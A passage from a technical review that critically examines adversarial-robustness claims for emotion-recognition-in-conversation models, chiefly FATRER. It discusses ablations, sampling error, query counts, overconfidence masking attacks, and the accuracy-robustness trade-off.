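(For FATRER-single under the joint attack on MELD, Mao and colleagues print 14.65% here and 14.56% in their main comparison.)

Without the reconstruction loss, the classifier still receives a mixture of the entire vocabulary. On IEMOCAP, this mixture alone accounts for 2.9 of the 10.9 points that FATRER-multi gains under the joint attack, and the reconstruction loss adds the other 8.0. On MELD, each accounts for about half of the gain. Under target-only attacks, most of the improvement remains without the reconstruction loss.

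A global view, in the sense of a vector that includes every word, therefore explains only a small part of the largest gain. The reconstruction loss might make that vector useful by keeping the topics distinct. But it might also help for reasons unrelated to the vocabulary, since a second task often keeps a network from overfitting. Training the baseline on reconstruction without giving the topic vector to the classifier would test this, but the paper does not include that version.

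Removing the reconstruction loss also changes how fast the model learns from the labels, because δ multiplies their gradient. Unless the optimiser compensates for this, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reconstruction loss.

### Other topic models

Mao and colleagues also built four models that add topics to the same baseline using a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses an utterance into a few numbers, here its topic proportions, and learns to reconstruct the words from them. The models give the classifier these proportions instead of a mixture of word vectors. Each model is named after the distribution of topic proportions it assumes in advance. The table shows accuracy after joint attacks.

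| Model | IEMOCAP, PWWS | IEMOCAP, TextFooler | IEMOCAP, TextBugger | MELD, PWWS | MELD, TextFooler | MELD, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.10 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 11.09 | 4.95 | 23.38 |
| VAE, Laplace | 6.50 | 4.48 | 7.05 | 10.01 | 5.54 | 20.72 |
| VAE, log-normal | 2.63 | 2.57 | 6.12 | 12.28 | 5.74 | 22.82 |
| VAE, Dirichlet | 7.52 | 13.05 | 15.57 | 13.47 | 8.71 | 25.32 |
| VAE, gamma | 4.49 | 13.42 | 12.54 | 15.05 | 11.29 | 24.92 |
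| FATRER-single | 14.56 | 14.52 | 17.52 | 14.56 | 8.32 | 23.19 |
| FATRER-multi | 15.00 | 19.13 | 22.50 | 17.23 | 12.28 | 26.28 |

According to Mao and colleagues, learning topics and context together already gives the topic-based models some robustness. This is true of the Dirichlet and gamma models, which beat the baseline under every joint attack, but the log-normal model falls below the baseline in four of the six joint-attack columns and the Laplace model in three. Across target-only attacks, the four VAE models fall below the baseline in 11 of 24 comparisons, so having topics is evidently not enough to make a model robust.

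The claim that FATRER beats the VAE models holds for FATRER-multi, which outperforms all four under every attack, joint or target-only. FATRER-single does less well. On MELD, the gamma model beats it under all three joint attacks, and FATRER-single falls slightly below the baseline under TextBugger. Both versions of FATRER draw on the whole vocabulary, so the difference between them must come from how they use the topics.

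Mao and colleagues also varied the number of topics from 5 to 1,000 on IEMOCAP, and FATRER-multi stayed more robust than the VAE model throughout. FATRER-multi's clean accuracy was highest with 80 topics, while the VAE model's was highest with 1,000.

### TodKat

TodKat also learns topics, but separately from emotion classification. In *Topic-Driven and Knowledge-Aware Transformer for Dialogue Emotion Detection*, Zhu, Pergola and colleagues (2021) inserted a topic layer into a pretrained language model and trained it to reconstruct utterances, then trained a classifier to predict emotions. Mao and colleagues attribute TodKat's weak robustness to this separation. Their target-only results support that view on IEMOCAP but not on MELD.

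| Model | IEMOCAP, PWWS | IEMOCAP, TextFooler | IEMOCAP, TextBugger | MELD, PWWS | MELD, TextFooler | MELD, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TodKat | 28.32 | 8.12 | 22.97 | 28.29 | 17.03 | 43.96 |
| CoG-BART | 42.57 | 26.73 | 44.36 | 28.50 | 11.22 | 23.96 |
| FATRER-multi | 46.14 | 31.88 | 44.75 | 31.68 | 17.43 | 38.61 |

Under TextBugger on MELD, TodKat keeps 43.96% and FATRER-multi 38.61%, which contradicts the paper's claim that its models perform best under all three attacks on both datasets. With 505 utterances, the gap would be 27 utterances, which could still be due to chance. Under TextFooler on MELD, the two models are nearly equal. CoG-BART, which has no topic model, comes within half a point of FATRER-multi under TextBugger on IEMOCAP.

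These models use different encoders and training methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of topics. Zhu, Pergola and colleagues isolated it on unperturbed data by removing TodKat's topics, which lowered weighted F1 by 1.9 points on MELD but raised it by 1.5 on IEMOCAP. Topic similarity between utterances was also least closely related to emotion similarity on IEMOCAP. Yet FATRER's largest robustness gains are on IEMOCAP. FATRER uses the emotion labels to train its topics, so they may suit the task better, or the gains may have less to do with topics than the paper suggests.

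### Whether the global view causes the gain

Alternatively, FATRER may benefit from an even more local view. Editing a speaker's earlier turns changes BERT's vector for an utterance but not the topic vector, which uses only the utterance's own words. This would explain why the gains are mostly larger under joint attacks. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the VAE models also compute their topics from the utterance alone, and two of them often do worse than the baseline. A simple control would give the classifier the plain average b instead of the topic vector. If most of the gain remained, it would not be coming from the vocabulary.

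Comparing an utterance with any set of fixed points might also help. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested classifiers that learn a small set of prototypes, which are points near typical training examples. The final layer receives only the distances between a text and these points. Across three encoders, three datasets and five attacks, attacks succeeded less often against the prototype version in all 45 combinations. On news topics, for example, prototypes reduced PWWS's success rate against BERT from 69.8% to 47.0%.

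These prototypes are not mixtures of the vocabulary, so a model can become more robust without FATRER's global view. The comparison is imperfect because the prototype classifier relies entirely on its prototypes, while FATRER also passes BERT's vector to the classifier. Sourati and colleagues found that models were less robust when they had very few prototypes or when training clustered examples too tightly around them.

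The attacks may instead have missed errors that the model still makes. PWWS and TextFooler use changes in the model's confidence to choose their edits. Suppose joy leads neutral by 4 points in the scores that enter the softmax, and a good replacement cuts the lead to 3. The probability of joy falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, which the attacker can detect. If the model multiplies all its scores by ten, the leads become 40 and 30, and both probabilities round to 100%. The predictions stay the same, but the search can no longer use the probabilities to identify good replacements.

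Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, made a classifier of film reviews overconfident without changing the label it gave any text. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, but fell back to 20.45% when the attacker rescaled the scores to a sensible range during the search. The general pattern was the same on a dataset of emotions in tweets. Some forms of adversarial training also made models overconfident by accident.

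Mao and colleagues do not report how confident their models were. FATRER's loss can keep a high weight on the emotion labels after the model has learned them, and training ran for hundreds of passes through the data. Both could raise confidence, but the baseline trained for as long, and the small gains are evidence against extreme overconfidence. In the film-review test, extreme overconfidence nearly tripled accuracy after PWWS, whereas FATRER-multi gained only 3.4 points under the target-only version on IEMOCAP. Milder overconfidence could still have contributed to the results.

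Rescaling FATRER's scores before the attack would directly test whether its robustness comes partly from misleading the attack's search. FATRER could also be tested on texts that already fooled the baseline, which requires no new search. Raina and colleagues found that such texts exposed some of the false robustness, but less than rescaling did. Sourati and colleagues' prototype classifiers generally did better than ordinary ones on texts prepared against other models, so their advantage does not depend only on misleading the search.

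As further evidence, Mao and colleagues plot the representations of attacked samples, which lie close around the originals. The plot covers only FATRER-multi, so it does not establish that the baseline's representations move further. A more informative test would run FATRER on the attacked text with the original topic weights, then on the original text with the topic weights from the attacked text. This would show how much of the remaining damage comes through the topics and how much through BERT.

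### Knowledge from outside the dialogue

TodKat uses another outside source, ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with people's likely intentions and reactions. For each utterance, it retrieves similar events or has a language model write suitable descriptions. In one *Friends* scene, the full model correctly labelled "Oh my God, you're a freak" as joyful, while a version without topic-guided selection of this knowledge predicted mad. Removing the knowledge altogether lowered F1 on all four datasets, by more than nine points on EmoryNLP.

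Unlike a fixed vocabulary, these descriptions differ from one utterance to the next and can add information that the text does not state. However, TodKat selects them based on the utterance, so an edit could make it retrieve the wrong event. The attack results do not show which effect is stronger. Mao and colleagues list results for TodKat without the knowledge source on unchanged data, but they attacked a released model and do not specify whether it included that source.

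There appears to be no published replication of FATRER's attack results, and no later ERC model that adds outside information and has been tested against the same attacks. Work on other kinds of text has improved robustness without such information. *ProTransformer* (2024) changes how attention combines the words of a text, and reports robustness comparable to most adversarial training methods without further training. Its tests cover news topics, film reviews and logical relations between sentences. Making the same change to DialogueTRM would provide a useful comparison for FATRER, because it would not give the model any new source of information.

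## Measuring robustness and comparing it with accuracy

After a target-only PWWS attack on IEMOCAP, FATRER-multi still labels 46.14% of utterances correctly and CoG-BART 42.57%. Their clean scores were 69.69% and 64.10%, so both models lose about 34% of their clean score. FATRER-multi therefore seems more robust when measured by accuracy under attack, but the two are about equal when measured by the proportion of the clean score lost.

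### One attack, three winners

Mao and colleagues published the first two columns of this table. The other two are calculated from them by subtraction and division. The clean scores are micro F1, which equals accuracy on IEMOCAP.

| Model | Clean | After attack | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATRER-multi | 69.69 | 46.14 | 23.55 | 33.8% |
| FATRER-single | 68.58 | 45.74 | 22.84 | 33.3% |
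| VAE, Laplace | 68.98 | 43.56 | 25.42 | 36.9% |
| Baseline (DialogueTRM) | 68.41 | 42.77 | 25.64 | 37.5% |
| CoG-BART | 64.10 | 42.57 | 21.53 | 33.6% |

The models' robustness ranking depends on both the measure and the attack. FATRER-multi has the highest accuracy after the attack, CoG-BART loses the fewest points, and FATRER-single loses the smallest share of its score. CoG-BART loses a larger share than FATRER-multi under TextFooler (58% against 54%) but a smaller share under TextBugger (31% against 36%).

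A model's accuracy after an attack depends partly on its clean accuracy. If PWWS had made exactly a third of each model's correct answers wrong, FATRER-multi would have ended at 46.5% and CoG-BART at 42.7%, almost the published scores. FATRER-multi's lead over CoG-BART after the attack therefore comes from its higher clean accuracy. A company choosing between the two would still prefer FATRER-multi, since it gives more correct labels with or without the attack. But its lead is not evidence that topics make a model harder to mislead. The comparison with the baseline is better evidence, because FATRER-multi and the baseline have clean accuracies within 1.3 points of each other.

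The share lost equals the attack success rate only if both scores come from the same utterances, and they probably don't. The clean scores cover the whole test set, while the attack seems to have covered about 505 utterances, of which FATRER-multi classified 233 correctly after the attack. If it had classified 342 correctly beforehand, the success rate was 31.9%, and if 362, it was 35.6%. Both counts correspond to accuracies within about two points of the published clean score. Mao and colleagues list attack success rate as one of their measures, but their main tables contain only after-attack accuracy.

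Even an exact success rate can mislead, because each model is attacked only on the utterances it labels correctly, and these differ between models. A weak model may label only obvious utterances correctly, such as "I'm so happy!", and these may be harder to attack successfully. Comparing two models only on the utterances that both label correctly would remove this problem.

With random noise, the relative drop in accuracy can differ from the success rate because noise can correct errors as well as cause them. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 utterances correctly, and misspellings make 12 of those labels wrong but correct 5 others. Accuracy falls to 53%, a relative drop of 12%, although the noise changed 20% of the correct labels to wrong ones. A search that skips utterances the model already mislabels cannot cause such corrections.

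Separate scores for each attack also overstate robustness against an attacker who can try all of them. FATRER-multi's lowest target-only score on IEMOCAP is 31.88%, under TextFooler. If an attacker used whichever of the three attacks worked on each utterance, the score would be at most 31.88%. It could be far lower if different attacks succeed on different utterances, but calculating it would require results for each utterance.

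### Averages over attack strengths

Hu and colleagues report weighted F1 at several perturbation strengths, which is more informative than a single score, but they also report an average, which depends on the strengths included. On IEMOCAP, standard adversarial training has a higher average than ordinary training over all six nonzero strengths, but over the three weakest, ordinary training averages slightly higher (59.64 versus 59.36).

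Both averages are correct, but they describe different attackers. Nobody has measured which attack strength corresponds to changing a few words in a dialogue. Until someone does, the full curve is safer to use than an average. The averages for MELD and IEMOCAP aren't comparable because they cover different attack strengths.

### Sampling error

The estimate of 505 attacked utterances comes from the rounding of the target-only scores on IEMOCAP. Coincidence is unlikely, because only about one in twenty percentages with two decimals is a multiple of 1/505 after rounding, and 23 of the 27 target-only scores on MELD are multiples too. This sample size may also explain why FATRER-single has two scores under the joint PWWS attack on MELD. The 14.65% in one table is 74 out of 505, while the 14.56% in the other matches no whole number of utterances and is probably a slip. The paper doesn't state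 the sample size, so anyone relying on the estimate should first confirm it in the code or the attack logs.

If n utterances are a random sample and the model labels a share p of them correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of FATRER-multi's score under PWWS is √(0.4614 × 0.5386 / 505) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval is about 42% to 50%, which includes CoG-BART's score. The gap between the two models is 3.6 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points. Two equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

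That calculation treats the samples as independent. If both models were tested on the same 505 utterances, a paired comparison would be more precise. FATRER-multi got 18 more right than CoG-BART, but the published scores don't show how many utterances only one of the models got right, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If FATRER-multi alone was right on 39 and CoG-BART alone on 21, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If the numbers were 109 and 91, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

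Utterances from one dialogue are also not independent. They share speakers, a topic and often a mood, and in a joint attack they share much of the text that the attacker edits. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of utterances per dialogue and ρ is the correlation between their results. An IEMOCAP test dialogue has about 52 utterances, so 505 consecutive ones would come from only ten dialogues. With a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 4.2 points. If the sample were spread evenly over all 31 test dialogues, it would be about 2.9.

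According to Hu and colleagues, IEMOCAP's first eight speakers are in the training data and the last two are in the test data. Every robustness score on the standard test set therefore describes how models handle only two actors. This is another limit that a larger sample of utterances can't remove.

Some of the published differences are more convincing. Under the joint PWWS attack on MELD, FATRER-multi scores 17.23% and the baseline 11.09%, which correspond to 87 and 56 of 505 utterances. If the utterances are independent, the 6.1-point gap is nearly three times its standard error.

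Training the same model again can also change the result. Raina and colleagues give a spread for each score in their film-review experiments, presumably from repeated training runs. For one model the spread was 0.19 points on clean data and 5.01 under TextFooler, so a score that is stable on clean data can vary much more under attack. Hu and colleagues trained each model five times, but their table of scores under perturbation gives no spread. Mao and colleagues averaged over epochs 200 to 300 when they compared numbers of topics, because the adversarial examples changed from epoch to epoch. There is no mention of such averaging in their main tables.

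### Query counts

The number of queries measures the attacker's effort. In joint attacks on IEMOCAP with no query limit, PWWS used about 800 queries against FATRER, 1.09 to 1.26 times as many as against the other models. Mao and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign that FATRER is harder to attack.

A high query count is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that succeeds can stop early, while one that fails usually goes through all its candidate words, so a model with a lower attack success rate tends to have a higher query count. The two measures therefore partly overlap. In the published form of PWWS, most of the queries also come before the first replacement. In the worked search with Anna and Ben, the attack used 25 of its 28 queries to get the original prediction, rank the words and choose substitutes. A long dialogue with many synonyms would take many queries even on a fragile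 model.

Mao and colleagues equalised the average number of queries for their main comparison, which makes it fairer because an attack with twice as many tries will usually find more errors. But they don't explain how they did this, and if they cut searches short, the comparison could favour models that take more queries to fool.

Accuracy after an attack can depend on how many queries the attacker is allowed. Suppose an attack can mislead model A on every utterance, using 200 queries for half of them and 600 for the rest. For model B, 200 queries are always enough. With a limit of 400 queries, A keeps half of its correct answers and B keeps none. Without a limit, neither keeps any. A participant probing a company's service would care about the limited result, and someone with a copy of the model would care about the unlimited one. Plotting after-attack accuracy at, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and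 unlimited queries would show both.

### A classifier that always says neutral

About 47% of MELD's utterances are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be about 47% accurate. No attack on the wording could lower that accuracy, so the attack success rate would be zero. Every after-attack score that Mao and colleagues report on MELD is below 47%. The highest is 43.96%, for TodKat under TextBugger.

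On IEMOCAP, where 23% of utterances are neutral, FATRER-multi beats a baseline that always answers "neutral" under all three target-only attacks, but not under any of the joint attacks.

A model that falls below the constant classifier under attack can still be useful in ordinary conversation, where nobody is searching for its errors. But the comparison shows that after-attack accuracy should not be the only goal, because a model could raise its score on MELD by predicting "neutral" more often. It would then resist attacks on the neutral utterances, nearly half of the total, but misclassify more of the emotional ones. Reporting macro F1 would make this visible, since the constant classifier's macro F1 on MELD is only about 0.09.

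Neither of the two ERC papers reports robustness for each emotion. On clean MELD data, Hu and colleagues' model has an F1 of 80.17 on neutral, 41.34 on sadness, 31.47 on disgust and 26.23 on fear. They note that it labels nearly half of the fear, sadness and disgust utterances as neutral. Rare emotions therefore leave few correct predictions to attack. The MELD test set has 50 fear utterances, so a random sample of 505 would contain about ten, and the model might get two or three of them right. That is too few for a meaningful attack success rate, so measuring robustness on fear would require the full test set, and preferably several datasets.

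Robustness probably differs between emotions. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the wider field, cites research that found accuracy and robustness varied between classes, particularly after adversarial training. Reweighting the classes during training to correct this imbalance lowered overall performance. Hu and colleagues had a similar difficulty on unperturbed data. They gave rare emotions more weight on IEMOCAP and EmoryNLP but not on MELD, where doing so worked poorly.

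### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Training a model to withstand attacks often makes it less accurate on unchanged images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple invented task.

The label y in their task is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of examples, and d weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time, but the average of the 10,000 predicts it correctly 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for high accuracy will therefore use the average.

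An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature remains as predictive as before, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

No cleverer classifier avoids the problem. Take the inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features are typical of the label −1. Without an attack, they make up 5% of the examples labelled −1, the ones where the strong feature happens to be wrong. Under attack, they make up 95% of the examples labelled +1. The classifier cannot tell these two groups apart. If it answers +1 for a fifth of such inputs, it loses one point of clean accuracy on the −1 examples and gains 19 points of accuracy under attack on the +1 examples. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability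 p and the classifier's clean error is at most δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on clean data and under attack.

The neighbouring utterances in an IEMOCAP dialogue resemble the theorem's weak features. Each is slight evidence of the speaker's emotion, but together they are strong evidence. An attacker who could shift all of them would reverse this evidence, as happened with bcLSTM when neighbouring utterances were replaced with lines of a different emotion. But the theorem assumes that the attacker can shift every feature a little, whereas PWWS and TextFooler change only a limited number of words. The theorem therefore shows how a trade-off could arise in ERC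 but does not prove that one exists.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers on real images and also found that smaller changes tended to fool the more accurate ones. One of its fitted formulas implies that raising accuracy from 60% to 80% shrinks the change needed to fool a model by about two thirds. The paper suggests that a model has to be sensitive to small differences to tell similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. Some ERC labels are similarly close, such as happy and excited or angry and frustrated.

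### The case against a necessary cost

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) responded to this argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while attacks in typical experiments move an image by at most 0.031.

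If all examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Moving an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. In their tests, the robust methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for some of them.

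Examples with different labels seem much less likely to be well separated in emotion data than in image data. Yang and colleagues had to set aside only a handful of the 73,257 training images in one dataset, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. In MELD, two utterances can both read "Yeah" but have different labels, so the distance between them is zero if the model reads only the target utterance. Context separates many such pairs, but readers would still disagree about the labels of some utterances after reading the whole dialogue, and no classifier can be perfectly accurate on those. Researchers could measure the problem by counting the test dialogues that are within an attack's word budget of a training dialogue with another label.

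The task Tsipras and colleagues constructed also violates the condition, because its normal distributions overlap. The two papers are therefore mathematically consistent, but they differ on which of two situations real data resembles. ERC data probably falls between those situations.

### Gains in both at once

The ERC results appear to show no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since both methods outperform the same network without them on clean data and under attack. The table gives the gains in points. For FATRER-multi, the attack is the target-only version of PWWS. For Hu and colleagues' full method, the gain under attack is averaged over all perturbation strengths above zero.

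| Method | Dataset | Gain on clean data | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATRER-multi | IEMOCAP | 1.28 | 3.37 |
| FATRER-multi | MELD | 1.68 | 2.77 |
| Full method of Hu and colleagues | IEMOCAP | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| Full method of Hu and colleagues | MELD | 0.81 | 17.00 |

The gains under attack cannot be compared between the methods, since one attacker changed words and the other changed numbers inside the network.

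These results show that the original networks could be improved in both accuracy and robustness. A trade-off could still exist, because it concerns the best accuracy available at each level of robustness. To find it, researchers would have to strengthen the defence step by step until clean accuracy falls. Hu and colleagues instead chose their settings using validation data and reported robustness only for those settings. Their perturbation budget on EmoryNLP was a tenth of that on the other two datasets, which may mean that stronger perturbations harmed accuracy there.

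Another possible explanation is dataset size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, because the perturbed images acted as extra data. As they added real images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. ERC datasets are small by comparison, with 5,810 utterances for training and validation in IEMOCAP and 9,989 for training in MELD.

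FATRER's clean scores fit this pattern, although it uses no adversarial training. On DailyDialog, by far the largest of the four datasets, FATRER-multi gains only 0.13 points over the baseline and FATRER-single 0.02. On EmoryNLP they gain 2.00 and 4.74. But the baseline was weak on EmoryNLP. Plain BERT scores 41.11 there, more than FATRER-multi's 39.13 and slightly less than FATRER-single's 41.87. Training one ERC model on a tenth, a third and all of DailyDialog, with and without the defence, would be a better test of the explanation.

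### How long to train

Accuracy also levels off earlier in training than robustness. Mao and colleagues trained models on IEMOCAP for 340 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested the models against the joint version of PWWS as training went on. Clean accuracy settled within 10 epochs, but after-attack accuracy kept rising, and the attack success rate kept falling, until about epoch 300.

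Developers usually stop training when accuracy on validation data no longer improves. Hu and colleagues allowed up to 100 epochs with a patience setting of 20, which normally means stopping after 20 epochs without improvement. If Mao and colleagues' result holds for other models, developers who follow this rule select a model long before it is most robust, and two papers can report very different robustness for the same architecture just because one trained longer.

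Mao and colleagues trained the baseline and the topic-based models themselves, but attacked the released versions of CoG-BART and TodKat, whose developers had no reason to keep training for hundreds of epochs after accuracy leveled off. Some of FATRER's advantage over these two models could therefore come from longer training.

The reason robustness improves for so long is unclear. The model may be moving its decision boundaries further from the training examples, so that an attacker has to change more words to cross them. Or the boundaries may stay where they are while the model becomes more confident. Once a classifier gets its training examples right, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger. Larger scores wouldn't help against a search that always finds a successful attack if one exists, but they could make PWWS fail.

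### Confidence that hides the errors

PWWS and TextFooler miss errors in overconfident models because overconfidence shrinks the changes in probability that guide their search. When probabilities are stored as 32-bit numbers, these changes disappear entirely once the correct label's logit exceeds the others by more than about 17.

Raina and colleagues also tested several kinds of adversarial training on film reviews. The table shows each model's average confidence on unchanged reviews and its accuracy under the PWWS attack before and after the attacker corrects the confidence.

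| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08% | 20.42% | – |
| The same model with larger scores | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 97.56% | 26.70% | – |
| Multi-step adversarial training with normalised gradients | 99.96% | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| DDi, another form of adversarial training | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% |

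DDi seemed to raise accuracy under attack by 40.7 points, but the gain was only 2.7 points after the correction. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales the gradients during training, which developers might include without thinking about robustness. Average confidence on clean data rose by only three points, so it is a weak sign of the problem.

The correction has three steps:

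1. The attacker divides the model's scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax, and picks the T that makes the probabilities fit the labels of some validation examples best.
2. The attack searches for adversarial examples using the rescaled probabilities.
3. The attacker gives the resulting texts to the original model and counts its errors.

Rescaling leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. Raina and colleagues recommend this correction as a minimum for every robustness evaluation because it takes little work and needs only clean examples. It was not enough, however, when they made a model so underconfident that it gave each label a probability of almost exactly 50%. Fitting the temperature to the validation labels left accuracy under PWWS at 27.58%, and only a direct search for the most damaging temperature lowered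 it to 20.86%.

Applying the correction to FATRER at epochs 10, 100 and 300 would test whether long training makes the model more robust. If corrected after-attack accuracy still rises, it does. If accuracy stays flat, the 290 extra epochs mostly made the model's errors harder for PWWS to find. The higher query counts don't distinguish between these explanations, because a search that gets no useful signal also needs more queries.

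Hu and colleagues' perturbation test should suffer less from this problem. It uses only the direction of the gradient and always takes a full-length step, so a small gradient does not weaken it. With two labels, multiplying the scores by a constant does not change the direction. The test would fail only if the model were so confident that the computer rounded the gradient to zero.

Raina and colleagues also found a training method that improves robustness even after the correction. It uses a very high temperature, which forces the network to push its scores for different labels further apart. With a temperature of 200, corrected accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The gain under attack is about ten times the loss on clean data, and the method would be easy to try on an ERC model.

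### What a comparable report needs

There appears to be no guideline from 2025 or 2026 for evaluating ERC models under attack, but recent papers on ERC and related topics contain relevant advice. When *Calling the Bluff* tested harmful chats, replacing characters with ones that sound or look similar raised F1 by 0.011. The paper warns against interpreting this increase as a benefit without an estimate of uncertainty. It adds that attributing robustness to a particular component requires matched ablations, in which only that component differs. Ben Khalifa and colleagues argue that scoring against a single label is insufficient for ERC.

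Together with the problems above, this suggests that a report on an attacked ERC model should include:

- the number of utterances and dialogues attacked, how the researchers chose them, and the clean accuracy on exactly those utterances
- the result for every utterance before and after each attack, so that others can compare models in pairs and combine attacks
- the number of edits allowed in the target and in each context turn, with target-only, context-only and joint results
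- after-attack accuracy at several query limits, including none
- macro F1 and results for each emotion, next to the score of a constant classifier
- several training runs, with intervals that treat whole dialogues as the units of sampling
- the number of training epochs and the rule for stopping, which should not depend on the test data
- results with corrected confidence, and on adversarial examples prepared against other models
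- for perturbations inside the network, the full curve, the number of gradient steps and the length of the perturbation relative to the signal
- a sample of altered dialogues that several people have relabelled, with more than one acceptable emotion where they disagree
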